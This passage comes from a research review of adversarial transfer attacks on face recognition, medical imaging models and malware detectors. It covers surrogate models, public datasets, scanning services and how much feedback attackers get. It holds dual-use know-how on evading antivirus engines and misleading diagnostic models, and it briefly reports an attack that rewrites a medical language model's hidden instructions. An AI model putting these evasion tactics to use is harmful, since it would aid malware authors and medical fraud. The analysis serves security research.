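Another explanation for the poor results, from Parlayıcı and colleagues, is that many published success rates were too high. They examined how 13 methods from 2021 to 2026 had been tested. Most tests shrank the whole photograph, or a box around the face, to the size the model requires. Only one method's test detected and aligned the face as deployed systems do.

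Cropping a photograph before shrinking it changes which pixel values reach the model, because shrinking discards most of them. In the tests, the usual method shrank a photograph from 256 to 112 pixels across. A deployed system would first crop the face to about 199 pixels and then shrink it to 112, so the face would be 1.28 times as large and the model would receive different samples of the perturbation. For a standard transfer attack that spreads its changes over the whole photograph, moving the sampling positions by only half an output pixel reduced protection against one model from 66.0% to 10.5%.

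With realistic alignment, the same attack's average protection fell from 54.8% to 24.4%. On Face++, the usual test predicted 72.0% protection and the realistic test predicted 13.0%. The protection measured from the service's responses was 13.1%. In earlier studies, surrogates and targets had often sampled photographs in the same way, which gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage, much like the shared training data that Richards and colleagues objected to. The threat model Richards and colleagues proposed covers what the attacker knows about data, classes and architecture, but not how the target processes an image before the model receives it.

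A cloak can recover much of the loss if its designer accounts for alignment when computing it, as LowKey's designers had done. Accounting for alignment raised the standard attack's average protection under realistic conditions from 24.4% to 74.6%, and added 27.3 and 43.4 percentage points for two attacks on Face++. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) presents a new tool that creates a reusable cloak from one photograph and was tested on ten models. Even if cloaks transfer better to current models, the objection of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues still holds, because a company can apply a future model to the photographs it has stored.

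### Voices and scores

Speaker recognition systems also compare embeddings or similar scores with a threshold, and some published attacks on them assume much more feedback than a cloaking user has. In *Who is Real Bob?*, Guangke Chen and colleagues (2019) assumed an attacker who cannot see inside the system but can send it recordings and observe its decisions and scores. The attacker doesn't know the threshold but can estimate it by raising a recording's score until the system accepts the recording. The attack made systems, including a commercial service, accept a recording as a chosen speaker in about 99% of cases.

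This result provides little evidence about attackers who see no scores. For example, someone calling a bank that verifies customers by voice would usually learn only whether the bank had accepted them.

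## Private models and data in medical diagnosis

Hospitals have strong reasons to keep patient records private, but many medical models start from a public model that an attacker can also download. An attack can then succeed even if the attacker has none of the hospital's images. The 2021 paper's main medical example, a hospital model that grades pain from facial expressions, does not illustrate this weakness.

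### The hospital that grades pain

Richards and colleagues suggest that such a model could help staff decide whom to treat first. They add that patients who want drugs to resell may be well funded. The example is hypothetical. The five studies they cite are about methods for recognising pain, in one case in horses, and none is about a hospital that uses a model.

Two of the four premises fit the example well. A hospital has little reason to give outsiders access to the model, and a patient who wants a surrogate would have to collect and label pictures of faces. The paper assumes without support that the patient learns nothing from the outcome, although a prescription would be a strong hint. It also assumes that the patient can alter the picture. PGD requires this because it changes pixels, but the hospital owns the camera, so patients control only their faces. They may do better to change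 their expression than to use PGD.

Richards and colleagues cite a commentary from a 2018 debate as evidence that definitions of pain compete. In that debate, *Reconsidering the International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain* (Cohen, Quintner and van Rysewyk, 2018) proposed defining pain through a person's sense of threat to their body or existence. According to *Don't tell me, show me*, the association instead defined pain in 2020 as an unpleasant experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling such an experience. Neither definition includes grades, so two hospitals could grade pain differently while agreeing on what it is, or both use a scale from 0 to 10 while disagreeing.

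Different grading scales would also be a smaller obstacle here than an unknown list of objects, because the patient wants a high grade whether the hospital uses four grades or eleven. The patient therefore needs a targeted attack. Richards and colleagues tested untargeted attacks, which would count a change from "moderate" to "none" as a success even though the grade fell.

### Who would gain, and what they would see

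Doctors, insurers and drug companies have clearer motives than the patient. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) focus on the United States, where insurers often pay for each service separately and use automated systems to look for fraudulent claims. They put medical fraud at $250 billion a year. One common practice is upcoding, or billing for a related but more expensive service than the one the doctor performed.

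Some adjustments involve no false statement. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It recommended billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Doctors presumably learned this from the feedback of earlier rejections, and the society passed it on to those who had not yet filed a claim.

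Finlayson and colleagues expect similar tactics if insurers start to check images. If an insurer pays to remove a mole only when a classifier calls it malignant, a fraudulent dermatologist might first send in pictures of other patients' moles. The insurer could detect this, because skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, according to *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018). A small perturbation to the patient's own image would change the diagnosis but keep those distinctive features.

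The two articles describe the first four attackers below. What each would see follows from how the money or the decision reaches them.

| Attacker | Aim | What the attacker would see |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | Make harmless moles look malignant | Whether the insurer pays each claim |
| Doctor treating severe pain | Keep a patient's opioid risk score low | Whether the insurer approves the prescription |
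| Drug company | Make tumours look smaller after treatment | The result of the trial |
| Insurer | Make fewer eyes qualify for surgery | The diagnosis, and perhaps the scores |
| Intruder in a hospital's network | Cause wrong diagnoses | Possibly nothing |

The dermatologist can file many claims and gets an answer to each, but waiting for each answer before filing the next claim could take decades. The drug company may have only one chance, since a suspicious result could end the product's prospects. But if the regulator announced which software would measure the tumours, the company could probably test its scans on a copy first. The intruder is the closest of the three to an attacker who gets no feedback, and has the least obvious way of making money from a wrong diagnosis.

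None of these examples is a documented real case. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, and Apruzzese and colleagues found no such attack in any field when they searched the AI Incident Database in 2023. Such attacks could be hard to notice in medicine, because specialists often disagree about borderline images and a reviewer would have little reason to object if an attacker altered only those. The known frauds, however, did not require a surrogate model. For example, a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for 22 years had performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

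### How secret medical data is

In the United States, the privacy rule under HIPAA, a 1996 health insurance law, restricts what hospitals may disclose about identifiable patients. The GDPR's special protection for biometric data also covers health data. When hospitals share records for research or product development, contracts commonly limit who may use them and for what purpose. An outsider therefore cannot easily obtain the images a hospital used to train its model.

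But these laws protect people's identities and do not require every image to stay secret. Under HIPAA, a hospital may release records after removing 18 kinds of identifying detail. Several institutions have published large collections:

- CheXpert, from Stanford, contains about 224,000 chest X-rays.
- MIMIC-CXR contains about 377,000 chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston. Users have to complete a training course and sign a data use agreement.
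- ChestX-ray14 contains 112,120 chest X-rays, and a collection on the competition website Kaggle contains 88,702 photographs of retinas.

The agreement for MIMIC-CXR would deter some attackers, because they would have to identify themselves, but it does not make the images secret.

Hospitals also expose images by accident. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, where they could be opened without hacking tools.

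An attacker can skip much of the work of training a surrogate by downloading a medical model. In 2025, Google released MedGemma, a family of models for medical text and images whose weights anyone can download after accepting the terms of use. If a hospital adapts such a model with its own records, those records may remain private even though most of what the model learned is public.

### Different codes and grades

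Class lists in medicine vary and are slow to change. According to the 2018 article by Finlayson and colleagues, terminology differs considerably between hospitals' record systems, even when the same company supplied them. As recently as 2013, most American hospitals classified diagnoses with the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, published in 1978, although the tenth had appeared in 1990. The code for metabolic syndrome is 277.7 in the American version of the ninth edition and E88.81 in that of the tenth.

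Such codes aren't secret, though. Doctors need them to file claims, so an attacker who wants to mislead a billing model can look them up. The labels of an image classifier are harder to guess. CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 each have 14 labels for chest X-rays, but only seven describe the same findings in both, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart. Only CheXpert has a label for fractures, for instance, and only ChestX-ray14 has one for hernias. An attacker's surrogate trained on one dataset would have a class overlap of 50% with a target trained on the other.

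Hospitals can also grade the same disease differently. The Kaggle collection grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. Bortsova and colleagues combined these grades into two classes, with grades 2 to 4 meaning that a patient needs a referral. Suppose an attacker's surrogate predicts five grades and the hospital's model predicts two classes. A perturbation that changes grade 2 to grade 3 succeeds on the surrogate but leaves the patient in the referral class. A change from grade 2 to grade 1 would succeed on both. The attacker can work this out from the medical decision that depends on the labels, without knowing the hospital's exact labels.

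### What happens when data and architecture differ

Bortsova and colleagues tested transfer attacks in which the attacker cannot query the target, using three tasks: detecting diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, diseases in chest X-rays, and the spread of cancer in images of lymph node tissue. They divided the patients in each collection into two equal groups and trained each model on one group, so the surrogate could be trained on the same kind of data as the target without sharing any patients. They used two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and two attacks, PGD and the fast gradient sign method. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 1% of its range.

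They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, a model that guesses has 0.5, and a model that ranks every such pair wrongly has 0. The table shows the target's AUC when both models started from random weights.

| Surrogate | Retina | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
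| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same architecture, half as many other patients | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Other architecture, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Other architecture, other patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The third row comes closest to the attacker of Richards and colleagues, who knows the architecture but not the data. The attacker in that row does about 70% as much damage to the AUC as one who has the same data for retinal and chest images, but only 43% as much for lymph nodes. Private data therefore helps the defender, but how much depends on the task. For retinal images, a different architecture reduced the damage about as much as different data did, and it reduced the damage more for the other two tasks.

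Bortsova and colleagues shuffled the pixels of each perturbation and applied it again. The shuffled perturbations hardly changed the AUC, so random noise does not explain these results.

Earlier medical studies missed the effect of private data because they trained the surrogate on the target's data. In the 2018 experiments of Finlayson and colleagues, a transfer attack reduced a retina classifier's accuracy from 91.0% to 0.01%, but the surrogate shared the classifier's training data, architecture and pretraining.

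### Why a public starting point matters

Developers of medical models often have too few images to train a large network from scratch, so they take a network pretrained on ImageNet and continue training it on medical images, which is called fine-tuning. Bortsova and colleagues repeated their attacks with models pretrained this way. In the following results, both models were trained on the same medical data.

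| Architecture | Both models' starting point | Retina | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Pretraining raised the retina model's AUC on unaltered images from 0.86 to 0.94, but the attack then reduced it to 0. Pretraining did not improve the lymph node models, and it weakened attacks transferred between them. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that models that benefit more from pretraining retain more of what they learned from it and are more similar to other models with the same pretraining.

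A simplified example shows how this helps an attacker. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of four inputs, and the public model's weights are 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. The attacker and the hospital each fine-tune the public model on their own data, which changes every weight by 0.1. The attacker then raises the first and third inputs by ε and lowers the other two by ε to increase the score of the surrogate, the attacker's own fine-tuned model.

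| Model | Weights | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's surrogate | 0.6, −0.3, 0.2, −0.3 | +1.4ε |
| Hospital's model, same starting point | 0.4, −0.5, 0.4, −0.1 | +1.4ε |
| Hospital's model, other starting point | 0.4, 0.5, −0.4, −0.1 | −0.4ε |

Fine-tuning gave the two models different weights but did not change any of the signs, so the same perturbation works on both. Real networks are more complicated, and identical starting weights cannot be the whole explanation, because pretraining also increased transfer between different architectures.

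The most relevant experiment for a hospital with a small private collection used about 3,900 retinal photographs to train the target and about 39,000 from other patients to train the surrogate. With the same architecture and ImageNet pretraining, the attack cut the target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. With random starting weights, it only reduced the AUC from 0.61 to 0.60. The hospital could resist the attack by giving up pretraining, but its model would then be only slightly better than guessing. The attack had a much smaller effect on pretrained models in the other two tasks, reducing the AUC from 0.69 to 0.58 for chest images and from 0.79 to 0.73 for lymph nodes.

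Richards and colleagues trained every model from scratch to control how much data the models shared. Their experiments therefore leave out an advantage that many real attackers would have.

The tests by Bortsova and colleagues favoured the attacker in other ways. Both groups of patients came from the same collection, with the same labels, and the altered images went straight into the network. A real hospital may use different scanners, grades and image processing. However, each attack used only one surrogate and a standard method, and newer attacks can do better.

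### Attacks on newer medical models

Pathologists now have foundation models trained on very large numbers of tissue images. Like ImageNet models, they can convert a new image into an embedding. A hospital can then train a small classifier on the embeddings with its own labels.

In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used one such model, UNI2-h, to make a single noise pattern that an attacker can add to any tissue image. The pattern makes an image's embedding as different as possible from the original. The attacker needs neither the hospital's classifier nor its class list. In a test with nine kinds of tissue, the accuracy of a classifier built on UNI2-h fell to 12.27%, close to the 11% expected from guessing.

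The same pattern also reduced accuracy on models not used to create it, from 97.23% to 25.52% for Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% for Prov-GigaPath. On images from a different collection, accuracy fell by only about 20%. An attacker who guesses the right foundation model but has unsuitable images may therefore do much less damage than in the main results.

Vision-language models give the attacker similar opportunities. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, tested an attack that needs no access to the target's weights. It works as follows:

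1. A language model writes a plausible but wrong diagnosis for the image.
2. Another model marks the medically important area, which the attack leaves unchanged.
3. The attacker changes patches of the background so that four public versions of the general-purpose encoder CLIP associate them with the wrong diagnosis.
4. The same calculation draws the surrogates' attention from the important area to the background.

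None of these steps uses an answer from the target, so a no-feedback attacker could carry them out. Ghosh and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images from public medical collections, and a language model scored how well each answer had shifted to a plausible wrong diagnosis. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attack scored 0.79 on the general model InternVL and about 0.47 on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 0.68 on the medical model BioMedLlama-Vision and 0.39 on MedVLM-R1, another medical model, so medical training alone evidently did not determine how well a model resisted.

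The perturbation could change a pixel by up to about 6% of its range, six times the limit in Bortsova and colleagues' experiments. Lowering the limit to about 3% reduced the score on Gemini to 0.34. The scores are also not error rates, and a language model's standard for a plausible diagnosis may differ from a doctor's.

*Medusa* (2025) sets stricter conditions for attacking systems that retrieve similar medical images and reports before writing an answer. Its surrogates have different architectures from the target and were fine-tuned on different medical datasets. This separates the attacker's medical data from the target's more clearly than giving each of them half of one collection.

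Other recent attacks on medical models require much more access. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* assumes an attacker who can rewrite a service's hidden instructions or interfere with its fine-tuning. Such an attacker could, for example, make GPT-4 recommend unnecessary tests. This is a risk for hospitals that buy services from an untrustworthy supplier, but the paper doesn't show what an attacker who can only submit images could do.

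### What the FDA asks makers to disclose and secure

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers not to publish a medical model's architecture, starting weights or details of its training data, because this information makes it easier to train a similar surrogate. They also suggest using custom architectures and less pretraining, if accuracy does not suffer much. But they say the methods and data used to evaluate a model should stay public so that others can judge whether it is safe.

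This advice partly conflicts with draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that applications for approval describe the model and the data behind it. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, reads this as a growing expectation that developers openly explain their model's architecture.

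The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the FDA keeps trade secrets in an application confidential. The draft recommends a public summary that includes the general type of model and a description of the data. If a maker discloses that it uses a convolutional neural network, an attacker still has to choose among Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and many others. Naming a public foundation model would help the attacker far more.

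In the draft, the FDA also asks makers to consider security threats, including altered inputs that cause a wrong classification. The draft is not binding, and the FDA has placed the final version on its "B-list" of lower-priority guidance. Since 2023, separate legislation has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for dealing with security flaws and a list of the device's software components.

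Hospitals can make attacks harder without hiding the model. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues proposed that a scanner or camera store a hash of each image, a short code calculated from its contents, at the moment of capture. If someone later changes even one pixel, the image no longer matches its hash. This would detect changes an intruder makes to stored scans, unless the intruder can also replace the hash. A dermatologist who tilts the camera to an angle that misleads the classifier, or an ophthalmologist who sticks a printed pattern on the lens, would still go undetected because the image is already misleading when the device records it.

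## Private models and data in malware detection

Malware authors try to get past security software every day, whereas the patient who wants drugs is a hypothetical attacker. Richards and colleagues found malware detection especially motivating for this reason. They argued that antivirus vendors guard their data closely, keep their models private and use very different, constantly changing lists of malware families. These claims are at least partly true, but a malware author can often buy the victim's product and test files on it, and doesn't need to know any family names to get a malicious file accepted.

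### Verdicts and family names

A malware detector classifies a file, usually a program, as malicious or benign. Some detectors examine the file without running it, using features such as how often each byte value occurs, which text strings the file contains and which operating system functions it calls. Others run the program in isolation and record what it does.

*Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (2021) counts an evasion as successful if the detector labels the altered program benign and the program still does the same damage. The detector may be a single machine learning model or a whole antivirus engine.

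A family name identifies a group of related malicious programs, so it is more specific than a verdict of malicious or benign. It helps security staff choose how to clean an infected computer or work out who attacked it. Suppose a vendor uses one classifier to give both the verdict and the family name, with one class for benign files and three for malware families. The table shows the classifier's probabilities for a malicious program and two altered versions of it.

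| Class | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Family A | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Family B | 30% | 60% | 15% |
| Family C | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Version 1 changes the label from family A to family B. This would count as a success for the untargeted attacks that Richards and colleagues tested, but the vendor's software would still block the file. Only version 2 gets through, so the malware author needs a targeted attack. However, every detector has the class they aim for, so they don't need to know the names of the three families, or that there are three.

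The premise that the attacker does not know the class list holds for classifiers that sort malware into families. This would matter to an attacker who wants investigators to blame another group, because the attacker would have to imitate a family that the classifier recognises. But the malware author in the 2021 paper wants to avoid detection, and not knowing the list of families hardly hinders that.

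### Why the altered program must still run

*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) notes that an attacker who alters an image only has to keep people from noticing the change. A program, however, must still work after the attacker alters it, and the usual perturbation budget for images is a poor measure of whether the program still works.

In machine code for Intel processors, the byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and the byte 117 "jump if not equal". A change of 1 on a scale from 0 to 255 would be invisible in a pixel, but here it reverses the condition for a jump and may break the program. Large changes can be harmless. Adding a translation of the menus, for example, may enlarge a program by several megabytes without affecting how it works. The maximum norm cannot compare the two versions, because it requires inputs of the same length.

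If the surrogate takes features as input, PGD produces a new list of feature values. The attacker still has to find a working program with those values, and there may not be one. *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (2020) considers many published attacks impractical and covers only those that produce a program that runs.

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) mentions earlier work in which 98% to 100% of the generated examples also fooled other classifiers. Those examples were lists of feature values, so the figure does not measure how many working programs would have evaded detection.

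### A file that arrives once

In Suya and colleagues' example, the malware author cannot query the victim's detector before sending the malware. If it never contacts the author afterwards, the detector may have stopped it, or the recipient may never have opened it.

Suppose the malware author thinks the detector is equally likely to stop the file or pass it, and that recipients open one in ten of the files that reach them. If the file is sent to one recipient, the probability of hearing nothing is 50% + 50% × 90% = 95%. Hearing nothing therefore raises the author's estimate of the chance that the detector stopped the file from 50% to only 50/95, or about 53%.

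If 50 recipients are behind the same detector and decide independently, the chance that none of them opens the file if it gets through is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Hearing nothing back now raises the author's estimate that the file was blocked to over 99%. The author can therefore learn fairly reliably from a large campaign whether the detector blocks the file, but only after the launch, and the defender has 50 copies of the file to find.

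### Bought products and scanning services

A malware author can test the malware before launching it if the victim uses a product that anyone can buy. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, showed how much a local copy of such a product reveals, although their purpose was to check how reliable antivirus verdicts are. They installed 36 products on separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and disconnected them from the internet so that the products could not report the files to their makers. They scanned 356 files, of which 120 were newly disguised versions of known ransomware (malware that encrypts files and demands payment) and the rest were harmless.

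Zhu and colleagues repeated the scans with an internet connection and got the same results for 23 of the 36 products. At least on these files, an offline copy of those products accurately showed what the connected version would report.

A malware author who doesn't know which product the victim uses can consult a scanning service. VirusTotal, the best known, passes a file to the engines of more than 70 vendors and returns each engine's verdict. Some of these engines are closely related. ZoneAlarm, for example, uses Kaspersky's engine. Zhu and colleagues found a group of six engines, including those of BitDefender and ESET, whose verdicts over time were nearly identical for about 98% of files. A malware author may therefore be able to use one product to learn how another product's engine responds.

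Customers can also study the product itself. In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber examined Cylance's antivirus product and learned enough about its model to make it accept many known malicious programs. Cylance had not published the model, but had delivered it to customers' computers.

### What these tests miss

Uploading a file to VirusTotal makes it less secret, because the service may share it with security companies and has an interface that lists the latest submissions with every engine's verdict. Zhu and colleagues used this interface to select 14,423 files that other people had first uploaded on a single day.

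A file that evades detection when tested may also be detected later. Zhu and colleagues submitted their disguised ransomware to VirusTotal every day for about three months, and the engines detected more of it on the last day than on the first. On the last day, about three quarters of the engines detected nearly every file in one set of 60, and about a quarter did so in the other set, which used a different disguise. The experiment does not show that the submissions caused the improvement, since the vendors may have updated their engines for other reasons. Whatever the cause, a malware author who waits to use a tested file risks its being detected.

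Some criminal services have promised to scan files without sharing them with antivirus vendors. In 2018, a US court sentenced an operator of one such service, Scan4You, to 14 years in prison. An international police operation shut down another, AVCheck, in 2025. The existence of these services suggests that malware authors will pay for feedback, and that at least some of them can get it without showing their files to vendors.

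The engine on a scanning service may also differ from the one on the victim's computer. Zhu and colleagues found that the 36 desktop products disagreed with their VirusTotal versions on an average of 25.4% of the files in one ransomware set and 29.2% in the other. Three of the products disagreed on more than 90% of the first set, because the VirusTotal versions detected most of the files and the desktop versions detected none. Most vendors' engines detected a larger share of the malware on VirusTotal, so a malware author who relied on the service would be more likely to discard a file that would have evaded the victim's antivirus than to trust one that it would detect.

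For 13 of the 36 products, the results changed when the product could reach its vendor's servers. A malware author testing against such a server has to send it information about the file, and a flagged test may then harm the author far more than an unflagged one. The vendor can also change the model on its server without sending anything to customers.

A copy the attacker buys is even less informative if the victim has customised the product. A large organisation might set a stricter threshold, block every program not on an approved list, or train an additional detector on files from its own network. Assuming that the attacker gets no feedback is realistic for an outsider attacking such a system, but not for one attacking home users of a popular antivirus product that works offline.

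A malware author who cannot test at all may even make detection more likely by disguising the malware. Zhu and colleagues disguised 80 harmless programs with the same tools as the ransomware. About 75% of the engines wrongly flagged at least one of these programs, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The engines made almost no mistakes on 156 undisguised harmless programs. Many engines apparently treat the disguise itself as suspicious, and a malware author who sees no verdicts would not notice this.

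### One program, many names

Vendors do disagree widely about family names. Sebastián, Rivera and colleagues (2016), in *AVCLASS*, describe a tool that extracts the most likely family name from the labels of many engines. Their main example is an unwanted advertising program that ten engines had labelled. Five of the labels were:

| Engine | Label | Family name |
|---|---|---|
| VIPRE | Outbrowse (fs) | Outbrowse |
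| F-Prot | W32/Solimba.B!Eldorado | Solimba |
| Avira | PUA/Firseria.Gen | Firseria |
| K7GW | Unwanted-Program (0049365d1) | none |
| Agnitum | Trojan.Adware!VIApHWnNQWk | none |

Of the ten engines, four used the name Solimba, two used Firseria, two used Outbrowse, and two gave no family name. Sebastián and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the lack of a widely used naming standard and partly to vendors' priorities, since an antivirus product's main purpose is to detect malware, not name it.

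The tool, AVClass, first removes duplicate labels, because some engines copy others, and then removes general words such as "adware". It then looks for aliases, which are different names for the same family. It treats one name as an alias of another if more than 94% of the files with the first name also have the second, and more than 20 files have both. If 1,000 files had the name Solimba and 960 of them also had Firseria, the share would be 96%, and the tool would replace Solimba with Firseria. In the example, this gives five votes for Firseria and two for Outbrowse.

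Sebastián and colleagues applied the tool to 8.9 million files with labels from 99 engines. One family, Wapomi, had 12 aliases. In the largest collection of 7.25 million files, the tool found no family name for 19.2%. This share rose to 51.4% with labels from only ten engines, and to 77.9% with labels from four.

These figures support Richards and colleagues' claim that vendors' class lists differ, but part of the difference is only in the names. If a surrogate uses Avira's name for the advertising program and the target uses F-Prot's, an attacker who compares names will find no class overlap for this family, although both models have a class for the same programs. A perturbation that works on the surrogate does not depend on what the vendor calls the class.

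The surrogate and target may also use different classes. One collection of Android malware divided the DroidKungFu family into six variants, but antivirus labels generally treated it as one family. A surrogate with six classes for the family and a target with one would draw different boundaries, so a modification that changes the surrogate's label from one variant to another might not change the target's.

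Zhu and colleagues tracked the verdicts of 65 engines, rather than family names, on their 14,423 files over 396 days. The engines changed a verdict about 2.57 million times. In 68% of these changes, the engine was switching back and forth, typically returning to its earlier verdict the next day. About 67% of all changes coincided with an engine update, while in 15% the engine's version and update date stayed the same.

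The main data contain about 342 million daily verdicts, so on average an engine changed its verdict on a given file on fewer than one day in 100. A malware author who gets a verdict from the right engine today can usually expect the same one tomorrow. Engines differed widely, however, and AegisLab alone accounted for 14% of the changes.

### How secret the training data is

Many antivirus products send their vendors reports, called telemetry, on which files customers' computers contain, how common these files are and where they came from. A program that has been on a million computers for years is probably harmless, while one that first appeared an hour ago on a single computer deserves more suspicion. An attacker cannot reproduce this telemetry from a public collection, and altering the program does not help either, because every altered version is a new and rare file.

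The contents of files are much easier to obtain. *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers* (Ali and Eshete, 2020) describes EMBER, a public dataset with 2,351 features for each of one million Windows programs. Half of the labelled programs are malicious. EMBER does not include the programs themselves. Malware researchers share malicious programs fairly freely, but copyright often prevents them from redistributing benign ones.

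SOREL-20M, which the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs released in 2020, covers 20 million Windows programs. EMBER2024, released in 2025, covers more than 3.2 million files of six types, including Android apps and PDF documents.

| Dataset | Features and labels | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Yes | None |
| SOREL-20M | Yes | About 10 million malicious programs, altered so that they cannot run |
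| EMBER2024 | Yes | None, but it identifies each file by its hash |

Copyright limits what researchers can publish, but it is less of an obstacle for an attacker, who only needs to collect benign programs, not redistribute them. Ali and Eshete gathered 67,810 programs, 44% of them benign. The benign programs came from a website that offers free Windows software, and the malicious ones came from VirusShare, a public collection. The free programs may differ considerably from the business programs that a vendor sees on its customers' computers. This could matter particularly to malware authors, who want their programs to resemble whatever the vendor considers benign.

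The labels in public datasets also contain information about commercial detectors. EMBER's malicious labels are based on VirusTotal results, and according to *An Analysis of Android Malware*, 23% of security research papers used antivirus results as ground truth. If the victim's vendor takes part in VirusTotal, its past verdicts may have influenced the labels on which an attacker trains a surrogate. In that case, the surrogate is not independent of the target, even though the attacker has received no verdict on their own altered file.

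The evidence that malware-detection data is tightly held is therefore mixed. An attacker can train a reasonable surrogate for a detector that classifies programs by their contents, but not for one that also depends on what happens on millions of customers' computers.

### Studies with different amounts of feedback

Published attacks on malware detectors differ in what they assume the attacker knows and what feedback the attacker gets. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) introduced MalGAN, which trains a surrogate to imitate the target and then trains a second network to produce examples that the surrogate classifies as benign. Hu and Tan reported that this reduced the detection rate to nearly zero. However, the attacker has to know which features the target uses, in this case the operating system functions that a program calls.

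Ali and Eshete assume an attacker who knows only that the target accepts Windows programs and returns a verdict. They trained their own target, a neural network, on the bytes of 40,000 programs to make sure that it shared no training data with the surrogates. They then trained surrogates on its verdicts for 16,000 other programs. The best surrogate was an adapted version of Inception-v3, a public image classifier, and received each program as an image. They also tested surrogates for the model that comes with EMBER, using its verdicts on 150,000 programs, but in that test the attacker knew the model's features.

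| Target | Surrogate | Same verdict as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Same architecture | 80.1% |
| Neural network | Inception-v3 | 88.7% |
| EMBER's model | Same architecture | 97.1% |
| EMBER's model | Nearest neighbours | 89.9% |

Knowing the architecture, as the attacker of Richards and colleagues does, helped with one target but not the other. The neural network results are also less impressive than they look, because 83% of the programs in that comparison were malicious. If the target's accuracy of 93% applied equally to malicious and benign programs, a surrogate that called everything malicious would have agreed with it about 78% of the time. The comparison for EMBER's model used equal numbers of malicious and benign programs, so the same surrogate would have agreed with that model only about 50% of the time.

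Ali and Eshete measured how often the surrogate and the target agreed on ordinary programs, but did not measure evasion. They expected attacks that worked on a good surrogate to work on the target too, but high agreement does not guarantee this. Attacks can also transfer from a surrogate with low accuracy, as they did against MetaMind's digit classifier.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of what an attacker would lose without feedback from the target. Such an attacker could train the surrogate on the programs' public labels instead of the target's verdicts. If the target is 93% accurate, the labels and verdicts would differ for about 7% of the programs, or 1,120 of the 16,000. These differences may matter more than their small share of the data would imply, because they are the target's mistakes, which are what a malware author wants to know about.

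Many targets would not allow 16,000 queries. *Single-Shot Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Malware Detectors* notes that most detectors limit queries, and proposes an attack that needs only one. If that query is the attack itself, the attacker sees no response from the target before attacking.

Gibert, Planes and colleagues (2023), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, needed no queries to the target detector. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network learned to give malicious programs features similar to those of benign software in general, so it didn't need to learn the boundary of any one detector. The attacker still has to guess which features matter to the detector, and Gibert and colleagues tested three common types: byte frequencies, operating system functions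 and text strings.

They found that the attack performed about as well as MalGAN and that, on average, fewer engines on VirusTotal detected the altered programs. This is direct evidence that an attacker can evade some engines without feedback, and the attack needs no list of families. But an average over many engines is weak evidence about one victim's engine. If the number of engines that detect a program fell from 50 to 40 out of 70, a randomly chosen engine would still have a 57% chance of detecting it. The attacker could not tell whether the victim's engine was among the 40.

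Results on research models can be a poor guide to commercial products. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* reports that the evasion rate of one reinforcement learning method, which learns by trial and error, dropped to 48.3% against commercial antivirus products. Another method evaded a detector based on decision trees in 68.64% of cases but evaded MalConv, a neural network that reads bytes, in only 13.32%, so an attacker who tested on the first would badly overestimate their chances against the second.

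A private system may also depend on a public model. Gmail's malware detection uses Magika, a model that identifies a file's type, to decide which specialised detector should examine an attachment. Google has published Magika, so an attacker can study it on their own computer, although the specialised detectors remain private. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file was enough to make Magika misidentify its type in 90% of cases, which could send the file to an unsuitable detector. After the researchers strengthened the model, an attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded in only 20% of cases.

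## How attacks fare when data and classes only partly overlap

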